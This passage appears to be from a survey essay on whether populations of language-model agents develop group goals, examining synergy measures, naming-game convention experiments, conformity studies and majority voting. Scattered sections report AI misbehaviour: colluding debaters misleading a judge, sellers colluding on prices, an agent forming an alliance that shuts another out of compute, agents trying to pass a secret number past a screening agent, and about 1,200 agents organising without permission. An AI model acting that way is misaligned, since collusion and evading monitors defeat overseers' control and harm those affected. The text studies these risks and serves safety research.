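In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the approach of Kenton and colleagues relies on someone labelling the mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes or a no. Their own measure, like the behavioural tests that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, scores how well a goal predicts a system's choices. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. The measure avoids the difficulty because it does not depend on whether a policy would change, so a frozen policy can score as high as any other. It covers several decisions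 together, so in principle it could score a group against a proposed group goal. However, it also gives a high score to a system that does the right thing by accident, which the test of changed mechanisms was meant to exclude.

### Proposed uses for language-model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues propose two main uses for their framework with language-model agents, and they test neither. Their only experiment is the pollution simulation.

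One proposed use of the framework is to find out whether agents that communicate, share a memory or act in a common environment behave like one agent and, if so, what that agent would be pursuing. An experimenter would have to change what the agents gain from their actions, let them adapt, and compare the result with what a single agent would do. The framework assumes that the agents have settled into policies that are rational responses to one another. According to the paper's appendix on applications, learning agents can instead cycle between policies, which this kind of model does not capture.

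The other is to check AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two models argue opposite sides and a judge decides. The method works only if the debaters are real opponents. If they colluded, they would in effect be one agent with some aim other than an honest debate, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like their theorem could help to rule this out. But the theorem gives little assurance here, because two frozen models with the same bias from training could steer every debate towards the same false conclusion without either adapting to anything. Their mechanisms would be fixed, so the theorem could show that the pair was not a non-trivial agent even while they misled the judge.

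## Whether the group holds coordination that its members lack

To run the causal test, a researcher must propose a goal and change what the agents gain from their actions. Another method needs only a record of what the agents did, which the researcher searches for information that the agents carry jointly but none carries alone. Finding some would be evidence that the agents are working together and not just side by side, but it would not show that the group has a goal. Riedl (2025) tried this method on groups of language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

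### Two coins and one question

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The *mutual information* between X and Y, written *I*(X; Y), is the average number of bits that learning X gives about Y.

Suppose two people toss fair coins in separate rooms, and the question is whether the coins landed differently, a relation logicians call exclusive or. Seeing one coin doesn't help, because the other is equally likely to match it or not, but seeing both settles the question. Now suppose both people watch the same toss, and the question is whether it came up heads. Either can answer alone, and asking the other adds nothing.

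| | First person alone | Second person alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did two separate coins land differently? | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Did one shared coin come up heads? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The bit in the first row is *synergy*, information that several components give jointly and none gives alone. The bit in the second row is *redundancy*, information that each of several components gives by itself. Most real cases mix the two, and some information is also *unique*, meaning that only one component gives it. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits the total into these parts:

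*I*(X₁; Y) = unique₁ + redundancy

*I*(X₂; Y) = unique₂ + redundancy

*I*(X₁, X₂; Y) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy

The data determine the three quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns. The researcher therefore has to add a definition of one of them, usually redundancy. The choice of definition doesn't matter for the separate coins, because a coin that gives no information by itself can't give redundant information.

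### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's game, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Identical agents tend to get stuck. On the paper's web page, Riedl gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If they all guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60, so they can keep swinging between the two forever. To hit 55, some agents must guess higher than others, for example five guessing 5 and five guessing 6.

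The main experiment ran 200 groups of agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and told each agent to begin with a binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range still possible. In the persona condition, each agent also received a short invented biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and also told agents, as a secondary approach, to consider what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to complement them. Riedl named this condition after theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think.

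### Three tests and two ways of shuffling

For each round, Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target and how far the group's total was from the target. He then classified each number as high or low. All three tests measure how well one round predicts the next.

The first measure, *emergence capacity*, is calculated for two agents at a time. It splits the information that the two agents' current guesses give about their next pair of guesses into the four parts above and keeps only the synergy. A group's score is the median over its 45 pairs.

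The second, the *practical criterion*, compares the group's error with the individual guesses as a predictor of the next error:

score = *I*(error now; error next) − sum over agents of *I*(agent's guess now; error next)

A positive score means that the group's error gives more information about its own future than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. If all ten agents carried the same 0.2 bits about the next error, the formula would subtract 2 bits. An error with two classes holds at most 1 bit, so the score would be −1 or lower even if there was synergy.

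The third test concerns trios. *I*₃ is the information that three agents' guesses jointly give about the next error, and *G*₃ is the part of it that the best pair among them doesn't already give:

*G*₃ = *I*₃ − largest *I*₂ among the three pairs

To find out what scores would arise without coordination, Riedl recomputed the tests on shuffled records. One shuffle swaps guesses among agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but removes any lasting difference between agents. The other rearranges short blocks of rounds, which breaks the connection between successive blocks. A group's corrected score is its real score minus the median score of its shuffled records.

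### What the groups did

Groups in the three conditions succeeded about equally often. Whatever the prompts changed about how the agents coordinated, they made no statistically significant difference to the success rate.

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of groups had a *p*-value below 0.05. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, so chance alone would put about 5 per cent of groups below 0.05. The evidence comes instead from combining all the groups by Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of their *p*-values. The combined *p*-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ in every condition. Many weak results can add up to a strong one. If 600 groups each had a *p*-value of 0.3, none would be significant alone, but the combined value would be about one in a million.

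The combined result therefore suggests a small tendency spread over many groups. But combining groups also adds up errors, so if the shuffled records misrepresented uncoordinated agents even slightly, that error could produce a strong result across 600 groups. A separate test of the corrected scores was also positive in all conditions, though least clearly in the theory-of-mind condition (*p* = 0.02).

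More groups were individually significant on the emergence capacity measure, at 32 per cent overall. The figure was 37 per cent with plain prompts, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with theory of mind. The theory-of-mind condition, which Riedl considers the most coordinated, thus had the fewest groups with detectable synergy between pairs. The project page nevertheless credits the theory-of-mind prompt with strong and sustained emergence capacity.

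The ranking also depends on the analysis. Riedl repeated the test with three classes of guess instead of two, and corrected for uncoordinated behaviour in two ways. This table gives the *p*-values:

| What Riedl removed from the data | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's steady trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| The behaviour of simulated agents doing a plain binary search | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

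The first correction leaves synergy in every condition except theory of mind, and the second leaves it only in that condition. Riedl prefers the second because it removes what agents would do if each followed the feedback on its own, and he attributes the lack of synergy in the theory of mind condition under the first correction to sparse data. His reasons are plausible, but a reader who preferred the first correction would reach the opposite conclusion about which prompt produces synergy.

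The trio test separates the conditions more clearly. Corrected *I*₃ was about zero with plain prompts and with personas, and well above zero with theory of mind (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl concludes that the first two kinds of group were chaotic and that the third had settled into a stable pattern. But a group that swung regularly between too high and too low would also have a corrected score of zero in some of his checks, because they shuffled rounds in blocks of two, which would leave that pattern unchanged.

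*G*₃ was about zero in the theory-of-mind groups, so a third agent added almost no information beyond the best pair. As Riedl acknowledges, these groups were stable because their agents were aligned in pairs, which made the information largely redundant. Most of the evidence that the third prompt made the group more of a unit is therefore evidence that its agents carried the same information.

Agents did develop different habits. Riedl fitted statistical models that allow each agent its own average guess and its own rate of change. Reliable differences between agents appeared in more of the groups with personas than of those without, and in still more of the groups with theory of mind. It did not matter which personas a group received. Some agents cited their invented lives as a reason, and one compared guessing numbers with herding cattle.

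### Whether synergy helped

Losing groups play longer, which gives coordination more time to develop and could make synergy look harmful. To avoid this, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only, and adjusted statistically for the 23 per cent of groups that had finished before then. Neither quantity predicted success alone, but their interaction did (*β* = 0.24, *p* = 0.014), meaning that synergy was more strongly associated with success in groups that also had redundancy. In the game, agents have to respond to the same feedback while making different guesses. Riedl did not randomise synergy or redundancy themselves, so something else about these groups could explain the link.

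He also estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by about 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly zero to 7 and *p* = 0.053. He calls this result marginal in the body of the paper and significant in the appendix. The estimate is weak support for the claim that synergy made groups win, since the prompt did not reliably raise success overall.

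Riedl then ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models. The table gives the percentage of groups that found their number.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Groups with personas succeeded more often in all four models. In three of them, groups with both personas and the theory-of-mind instruction succeeded less often than groups with personas alone, though with 100 groups some of these differences could be due to chance. When Riedl combined the groups, all four models showed significant emergence capacity, including the small Llama model, whose groups mostly failed. On the practical criterion, 3.3 per cent of the small model's groups were individually significant, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the small model's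 combined *p*-value was 1.

Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, often got stuck. An agent that had learned that 8 was too low and 9 too high would keep rereading the instructions, looking for a whole number between them, because it did not see that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

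### Should claims of emergence rest on this method?

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want the field to adopt information decomposition generally. Researchers now say "emergence" when a team of agents beats its best member, when a person with an AI system does better than either alone, and when a network's abilities can't be clearly traced to one of its parts. Riedl and Rosas would call behaviour emergent only if the components carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Their main argument is that simpler measures conflate different cases. Ten agents might jointly predict the group's next move because they all have the same information or because each has a different part of it, and a single figure for their joint information doesn't distinguish the two.

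The paper provides a shared vocabulary and a checklist, but it is not independent support for the experiment, because Riedl is a co-author and Fernando Rosas helped develop the theory behind the tests. Its summary of the guessing game also omits the equal success rates and the 3.5 per cent.

They accept that the theory leaves analysts to choose what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look and how to define redundancy. So whether a group has synergy depends partly on these choices, much as Abel and colleagues argue that agency does. The definition of redundancy is the most disputed choice. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) compares the rival definitions on twenty desirable properties, of which the best satisfies sixteen and the worst five. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that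 three of these properties cannot all hold at once, so no definition can satisfy all twenty.

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a company releases a program only if two reviewers both approve, and each approves half the time, independently. One reviewer's answer gives 0.311 bits about the release, and both answers give 0.811. Subtracting the third equation above from the sum of the first two gives

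redundancy − synergy = *I*(X₁; Y) + *I*(X₂; Y) − *I*(X₁, X₂; Y)

which here is −0.189. The difference is fixed, but the two amounts are not. If redundancy is zero, synergy is 0.19 bits. If redundancy takes its largest possible value, 0.311, synergy is 0.50.

Riedl's main analysis used one definition of redundancy, called *I*min, and he checked it against another, minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy at the smaller of the two single-source values. He chose MMI because, he reasoned, it overestimates redundancy and so makes the synergy estimate more conservative. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, show that it makes the estimate less conservative. The difference between synergy and redundancy is the same under every definition, so MMI, which gives the most redundancy of any definition that never yields negative amounts, also gives the most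 synergy. They were criticising a study of symptoms that influence one another, but the point applies equally here. In simulations where two factors added up without interacting, MMI still gave noticeable synergy in 86 per cent of cases.

The check was also weak because *I*min and MMI give the same answer in all the standard examples that Van Santen and colleagues list. Riedl and Rosas recommend a second definition that could disagree with the first.

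This matters most for emergence capacity, which concerns predicting both agents' next guesses. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each stays on its current side, high or low, nine times in ten. Each agent's current guess gives 0.53 bits about the next pair of guesses, and the two together give 1.06 bits, exactly the sum. Because the agents act independently, some definitions of redundancy give zero synergy, but both of Riedl's definitions give 0.53 bits of synergy.

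Shuffling might remove this false synergy, depending on how it is done. The body of Riedl's paper describes a shuffle that preserves each agent's own dynamics, so the shuffled pair would also score 0.53 and the corrected score would be zero. But the appendix describes moving blocks of rounds for all agents together. With blocks of two, this breaks about half the links between successive rounds. The shuffled pair would then score only about 0.14, and two agents that ignored each other would appear to have synergy. A persona is likely to give an agent steady habits, which might therefore explain part of the high score in the persona condition. The practical criterion and the trio test avoid the dispute over redundancy because they use only mutual information.

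All three tests have to cope with short records. In a small sample, random gaps look like patterns. For three variables with *L* classes each and *N* observations, Van Santen and colleagues give the average inflation of synergy over redundancy as approximately

(*L* − 1)³ / (2*N* ln 2) bits

Ten rounds contain nine steps from one round to the next. With *N* = 9, the formula gives 0.08 bits for two classes and 0.64 for three, though it is only rough for so few observations. To reduce this inflation, Riedl used two classes, mostly limited the tests to pairs and trios, and added small amounts to every count so that none was zero. *An Approximation Scheme for Multivariate Information based on Partial Information Decomposition* (2020) supports the use of pairs and trios, finding that estimates involving fewer variables at once are less biased. The shuffled records are as short as the real ones,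 so subtracting their scores should remove much of the inflation. Because the tests mostly cover pairs and trios, they can miss coordination that exists only among four or more agents.

### A division of labour is not an aim

Even if every measurement is right, synergy doesn't require a goal, because it is only a relation between parts and a whole. The two coins have no goals, yet they have as much synergy as two yes-or-no variables can have about a third one. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition into the result and notes that simple processes of contagion also produce such structure. A group can also have a goal without synergy. If ten copies of an agent look for the same missing file, and each would carry on if the others stopped, the group is goal-directed but its members are redundant.

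In the guessing game, each agent's prompt stated that its goal was to help the group reach the target number, so every member and the experimenter shared the group's goal. No member had the pattern of high and low guesses that adds up to the target. The theory-of-mind prompt encouraged even this pattern by telling agents to complement one another, although Riedl did not assign the roles. The groups resemble Xu's bidding swarm, where the researchers supplied the aim and the agents worked out who should do what.

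The agents' problem also exists only because there are several of them. A single agent that could choose the total, from 0 to 500, would need at most nine guesses. Riedl states that he did not set out to show that a team beats a single agent, and it would be surprising if one did on this task. The colonies that chose well among eight nests are a stronger case, because the group succeeded at a task that its members failed at individually.

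An experimenter could test whether a group like Riedl's is goal-directed as a group by changing the target in the middle of a game, or by replacing one agent with a program that always guesses 50. Agents that were each doing a strict binary search would often fail to recover, because they would already have ruled out the numbers they now needed. A group that found the new total by redistributing the guesses would be reaching the same outcome in a different way.

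## Whether populations of agents form preferences or aims that no member had

The agents in Riedl's guessing game shared an aim from the start and only had to divide the work. Members who want different things can also reach a group decision if somebody gives them a rule for combining their views, as with the three reviewers or the countries that voted on pollution. The strong claim about populations is that a preference can arise from the members' interactions alone, when no member has it and no rule supplies it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which language models play a matching game.

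### A game of matching letters

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, mostly used populations of 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists the results of its last five meetings and tells it to maximise its own score. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a population, so no agent has a reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

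With each of the four models in the study (three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet), populations still settled on one letter that every agent used. With three of the models, this took about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents settled about as fast, and populations choosing among all 26 letters also agreed.

A population can agree on something without preferring it, as when all the drivers in a country keep to one side of the road though either side would do. But if the population had no preference among the letters, each would have won about equally often, and some won more often than others. The researchers then narrowed the list to two letters, Q and M. In every model, an agent with no history chose between them about evenly, yet populations of such agents settled on one more often than the other. The result with ten letters was less clear, because agents on two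 of the models already leaned towards some letters before their first meeting.

### Where the lean comes from

Flint Ashery and her colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by recording the agent's choices after each likely history. The agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first meeting and 48.7 per cent in its second, neither reliably different from half, but 56.3 per cent in its third. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and dropped one that had just failed, but they did not treat the two letters alike after two failures. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the paper's figures, these two histories account for about four fifths of the lean toward M in the third meeting.

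A simplified version shows how far a small lean of this kind can carry a group. Suppose agents remember only their last meeting. They toss a coin for their first letter, repeat a letter that has just matched, and choose M with probability 0.6 after a mismatch. Let *u* be the share of agents choosing M in a given round. In a large population, both agents choose M in a fraction *u*² of meetings, and the two letters differ in a fraction 2*u*(1 − *u*). In the next round the share choosing M is therefore

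*u*² + 0.6 × 2*u*(1 − *u*) = *u* + 0.2*u*(1 − *u*)

The last term is positive as long as both letters are in use, so M's share grows every round. It rises from 50 per cent to 55, then 60, and reaches about 89 per cent after ten rounds. If the probability after a mismatch were 0.5, the share would not change.

Whether these agents "had" the preference depends on how they are tested. An agent with a blank history shows no preference when asked for a letter, but what the agents do after a failure fully explains the population's preference. That preference is therefore new only in comparison with the choices agents make with a blank history.

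### Whether the models were repeating a textbook

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged. They point out that the simulation's code trims an agent's options to the last letter that matched, which makes further matches on that letter more likely. They also suspect data leakage, meaning that the models had read about such games in training and were reproducing the known result. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and most recognised a coordination game and identified that the best move after a match is to repeat it.

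In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that every model they asked interpreted the game as having two players. If agents stuck to their first success, as the textbook advises for two players, different pairs would settle on different letters, preventing general agreement.

The objection is stronger against the agreement than against the bias. The trimming rule treats all letters alike, and a model that has read the literature would know that some letter wins, but not that M does. The original study also used random six-character strings, chosen so that a fresh agent was neutral between them, and populations still favoured one string. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, also showed a bias, so instruction tuning is not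 needed to produce it.

### Larger groups are more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the same researcher, replaced the letters with pairs of words that carry social meaning. It tested eleven pairs on four models, with 1,000 simulated runs of a 24-agent group for each combination of pair and model.

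Interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a leaning. Agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations leaned further that way. Agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African". A Llama agent with no history preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more preferred "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Agents on all four models started with nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his".

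Adding agents made the outcome more certain. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can determine the outcome in a small group, but in a large group chance averages out and the tendency in how the agents react determines it. The size beyond which the result is fixed ranged from 2 agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another, and the bias did not grow at a steady rate in between. A test with ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a thousand would behave.

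Simulating 10,000 language models directly would take too much computation, so the researchers built a table of the model's word choices for every possible memory. An agent remembers at most five meetings, and each meeting has four possible outcomes, because the agent and its partner each used one of two words. That gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. The researchers put each memory into a prompt and recorded the probability that the model would pick each word. Each simulated agent then looked up its memory in the table to get these probabilities. Runs with the table agreed closely with runs that called the models directly, but the results for the largest groups come from the table alone.

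For very large populations, Flint and colleagues dropped individual agents altogether. Their mean-field model, a kind of model that physicists use to replace many separate interactions with an average, tracks only *x*ₖ, the share of the population with memory *k*. When an agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j*, the table gives the probability *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) that the first agent comes away with memory *k*. Such meetings happen in proportion to *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, so

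rate of change of *x*ₖ = −*x*ₖ + Σ over *i* and *j* of *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term removes the agents that held memory *k* before their latest meeting, and the second adds those that hold it afterwards.

The researchers next looked for the states in which no share changes. With few exceptions, these were the two states of full agreement, one for each word. They then worked out what happens when a few agents deviate. A state is stable if the deviation dies out and unstable if it grows. In most combinations of model and word pair, either only agreement on the favoured word was stable or both agreements were. When both are stable, the starting point determines which one the population reaches, and the set of starting points that lead to a state is called its *basin of attraction*. All the agents start with empty memories, so a very large population always starts from the same point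 and ends at the same word. For Llama and the pair "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable, and large populations never settled.

All of this follows from one model's reactions to 1,365 prompts. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly studies information cascades, in which agents pass something on after seeing others do so, by comparing predictions from a single agent's measured responses with full simulations. The more such predictions succeed, the weaker the case for a group preference that cannot be found in the members. Even a preference that can be found in them would be easy to miss, because few testers would think to try the prompts that reveal it.

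### Whether a settled bias is a goal

A population that prefers a word is goal-directed only if it returns to that word after a disturbance and takes another route when the usual one is blocked.

Some populations do return to the option they favour. In the 2024 study, Llama 3.1 populations that started in full agreement on the weaker of two letters drifted to the stronger one without any outside push. The researchers also added committed agents that always used the letter the population had not agreed on. It took more of these agents to overturn agreement on the stronger letter than on the weaker one. The share required ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The committed agents never left, so those runs could not show whether the population would have recovered.

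*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a population of agents keeps an opinion after the agents that pushed it are removed. Each of 50 agents held one of two opinions and had no memory. A program repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the others' opinions and asked which one it supported. The researchers then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later withdrew them. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, agents on Google's Gemma 3 went back to favouring renewables, even after an influx of 225 stubborn agents. On a question about gender and biological sex, 35 stubborn agents were enough to change the population's opinion, and it did not change back after they were withdrawn.

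Both outcomes follow from one formula, which fitted almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is

½ × (1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)])

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and *m* is the majority, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own bias. Take *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1. An agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time, and a population that starts evenly divided ends up almost unanimous for it. But if fewer than about 40 per cent hold the first opinion at the start, the population goes the other way and stays there. With *β* = 2 and any *h* above 0.27, the population returns to the first opinion from any starting point.

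Neither outcome is evidence that the group had a goal of its own. The populations that recovered went back to the opinion their members already leaned towards. Those that stayed tipped held an opinion their members leaned against, which is closer to the strong claim, but they held it because someone had pushed them there, and a push in the other direction could have reversed it. De Marzo and colleagues call this misalignment, meaning only that the population departed from its own tendency. They estimate that it can happen for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma and about 30 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

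The naming populations are a better candidate, since they can form a preference that a fresh agent doesn't have, and some return to it. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom, though, so returning isn't enough to show a goal. To test for one, an experimenter would need to disrupt the preference, for example by awarding fewer points for matches on M. Each agent is trying to earn points, so the population would probably move to Q, and the bias would turn out to be a side effect of agents trying to match. The result would point to a group goal only if the agents kept using M despite losing points, or found a way round the change. Neither naming study tried this.

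*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) points out that patterns arise easily among simple parts, whereas norms and cooperation in human societies involve people who could gain by deviating. In the matching game, no agent can gain by using a different letter from its partner, so the convention never conflicts with any agent's interest. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that the agents were otherwise identical. It also describes the 2024 study as having only two competing conventions, but the main runs had ten and only the detailed tests had two.

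### Groups whose members have something to lose

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents interests of their own. The study covers 15 ways a group of agents can go wrong, each in its own small simulation. A conference version is titled *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*.

In the test for collusion, three sellers offered identical goods that cost them 10 to supply. In each of ten rounds they set a price and could send one another a short message, and the cheapest seller made the sale. The prompts did not mention coordination. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices climbed over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. In the main test for conformity, seven agents relied on popular sources, three checked specialist ones, and a summarising agent decided whether a news story was true.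 The popular sources supported the story, which was false. In a further test, a chain of agents passed along a medical case, and one of them played a senior clinician with a mistaken plan.

| Setting | Runs in which the group failed |
|---|---|
| Sellers with basic instructions | 1 of 5 |
| Sellers also told to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| Sellers also given a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |
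| Summariser accepts the false story | 6 of 10 |
| Chain adopts the clinician's mistaken plan | 0 of 10 |
| The same, with the clinician described as highly experienced | 10 of 10 |
| Two agents pass a secret number past a third that screens messages | 0 of 10 |

The samples are small, and the collusion results vary enough that 4 runs in 15 is only a rough guide. The conformity results are more consistent. In a separate debate about a faulty phone, the moderator initially favoured the correct repair while seven of the ten advisers favoured the wrong one, and it switched to the wrong repair in all four runs. When the seven were right and the moderator was initially wrong, it switched to the correct repair in three of four runs.

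None of the sellers needed a new aim to collude, because high prices served each one's instruction to maximise profit, much as in the market experiments that Pierucci and colleagues discuss. The alliances that formed when three agents shared a computer didn't require a new aim either. Each agent had a job that needed ten hours, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials the first agent promoted the third, passing over the second, and in some logs it described this as "creating an ally". When promotion was free, the two allies tended to finish their jobs and the second agent could not.

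Huang and colleagues treat this as a harmful monopoly, but their numbers can be read another way. No agent could afford to finish during the expensive hours, so at most two jobs could be completed, and simple turn-taking would have completed none. The alliance was unfair to the second agent, but it completed as many jobs as the rules allowed. When promoting an agent cost 80 dollars, the alliance broke down and only one job was finished.

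They conclude that safeguards on individual agents are not enough, because each agent can follow its instructions and the group can still produce a bad result. Warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed when the bad strategy still benefited the agents and nothing in the environment stopped it. In another simulation, five agents shared a server that slowed everyone down when they requested too much computing. Telling them to put the system first reduced the overload but did not end it. They propose changing the setting, for example with audits or with market rules that make collusion unprofitable. The case for this is good where incentives are the problem, but it is weaker as a general finding about safeguards, because most of the safeguards tested were sentences in a prompt, and training the agents differently might have done more.

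### Agents that gave up their own result

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents organised themselves without permission in July 2026, and that some of them gave up their own result for the group's. The agents had the same kind of task and sought the same kind of success before they had any contact, so the aim did not come from the group. The group added a division of labour on a scale that no single agent could have managed.

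The sacrifices are harder to classify, because an agent that cares only about its own result has no reason to give it up. Contact with the others may have changed what some agents were trying to achieve. But most of the activity came from a single model, which may have been disposed to help fellow agents from the start. Investigators could test this by offering the same bargain to a lone agent whose prompt only describes the others. If it accepts, it already had the disposition, but if agents accept only after long contact with one another, the interaction produced it.

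## Who sets the balance between speed and accuracy

A colony that chooses faster when it is exposed controls how much evidence it waits for. In an AI system, a program makes a similar choice when it decides how many answers to collect before committing to one. The simplest case is self-consistency, which takes a vote among several answers sampled from one model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that this raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

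Voting helps because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The error rate is 30 per cent for one sample, 16 per cent for a majority vote of 5, 8 per cent for a vote of 11 and 3 per cent for a vote of 19. Larger votes use more computing and, if the program draws the samples one after another, take more time.

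### What a vote removes and what it keeps

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as a tendency to choose one particular wrong option. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes follow no pattern.

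In the two-answer example, a right answer is (1, 0) and a wrong one is (0, 1), so the average answer is (0.7, 0.3). Bias² is the squared distance between the average answer and the right one, which is 0.18. Variance is the samples' average squared distance from the average answer, which is 0.42. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of the two combined, 0.42/0.60, or 70 per cent. If the program averages ten samples at a time, the variance falls to 0.042, the bias stays the same, and error-incoherence drops to 19 per cent.

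Hägele and colleagues checked this with OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They drew 320 answers to each question, averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers, and compared ten groups of each size. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change.

An ensemble is thus more consistent than the samples in it, including in its mistakes. A vote of 19 samples is right 97 per cent of the time on a question that each sample gets right 70 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent of the time if each sample is right 30 per cent of the time. Likewise, if a model takes a harmful shortcut in 70 per cent of samples, a system that votes on what to do will take it almost every time.

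The paper also found that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This held for 2025 models on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. A vote should therefore remove the largest share of error on long tasks. But Hägele and colleagues consider ensembling impractical for agents that act in the world, because these agents cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email.

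### Errors that every sample shares

The first calculation assumed that every question was equally hard. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of questions are ordinary, and each sample answers them correctly with probability 0.8. The other 10 per cent contain a trap, and each sample answers them correctly with probability 0.2. One sample is then wrong 26 per cent of the time. A very large vote is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the traps, so its error rate falls to 10 per cent and stays there. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that the voters' shared circumstances make each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

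*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) expresses the problem as a formula:

variance of the vote share = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *p* is the voters' average accuracy, *N* is their number, and *ρ* is the average correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is. If *ρ* is zero, the variance approaches zero as *N* grows. Otherwise it levels off at *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*. By this measure, correlated voters are never worth more than 1/*ρ* independent ones. In the example with traps, *ρ* is about 0.17, so a thousand samples are worth about six independent ones.

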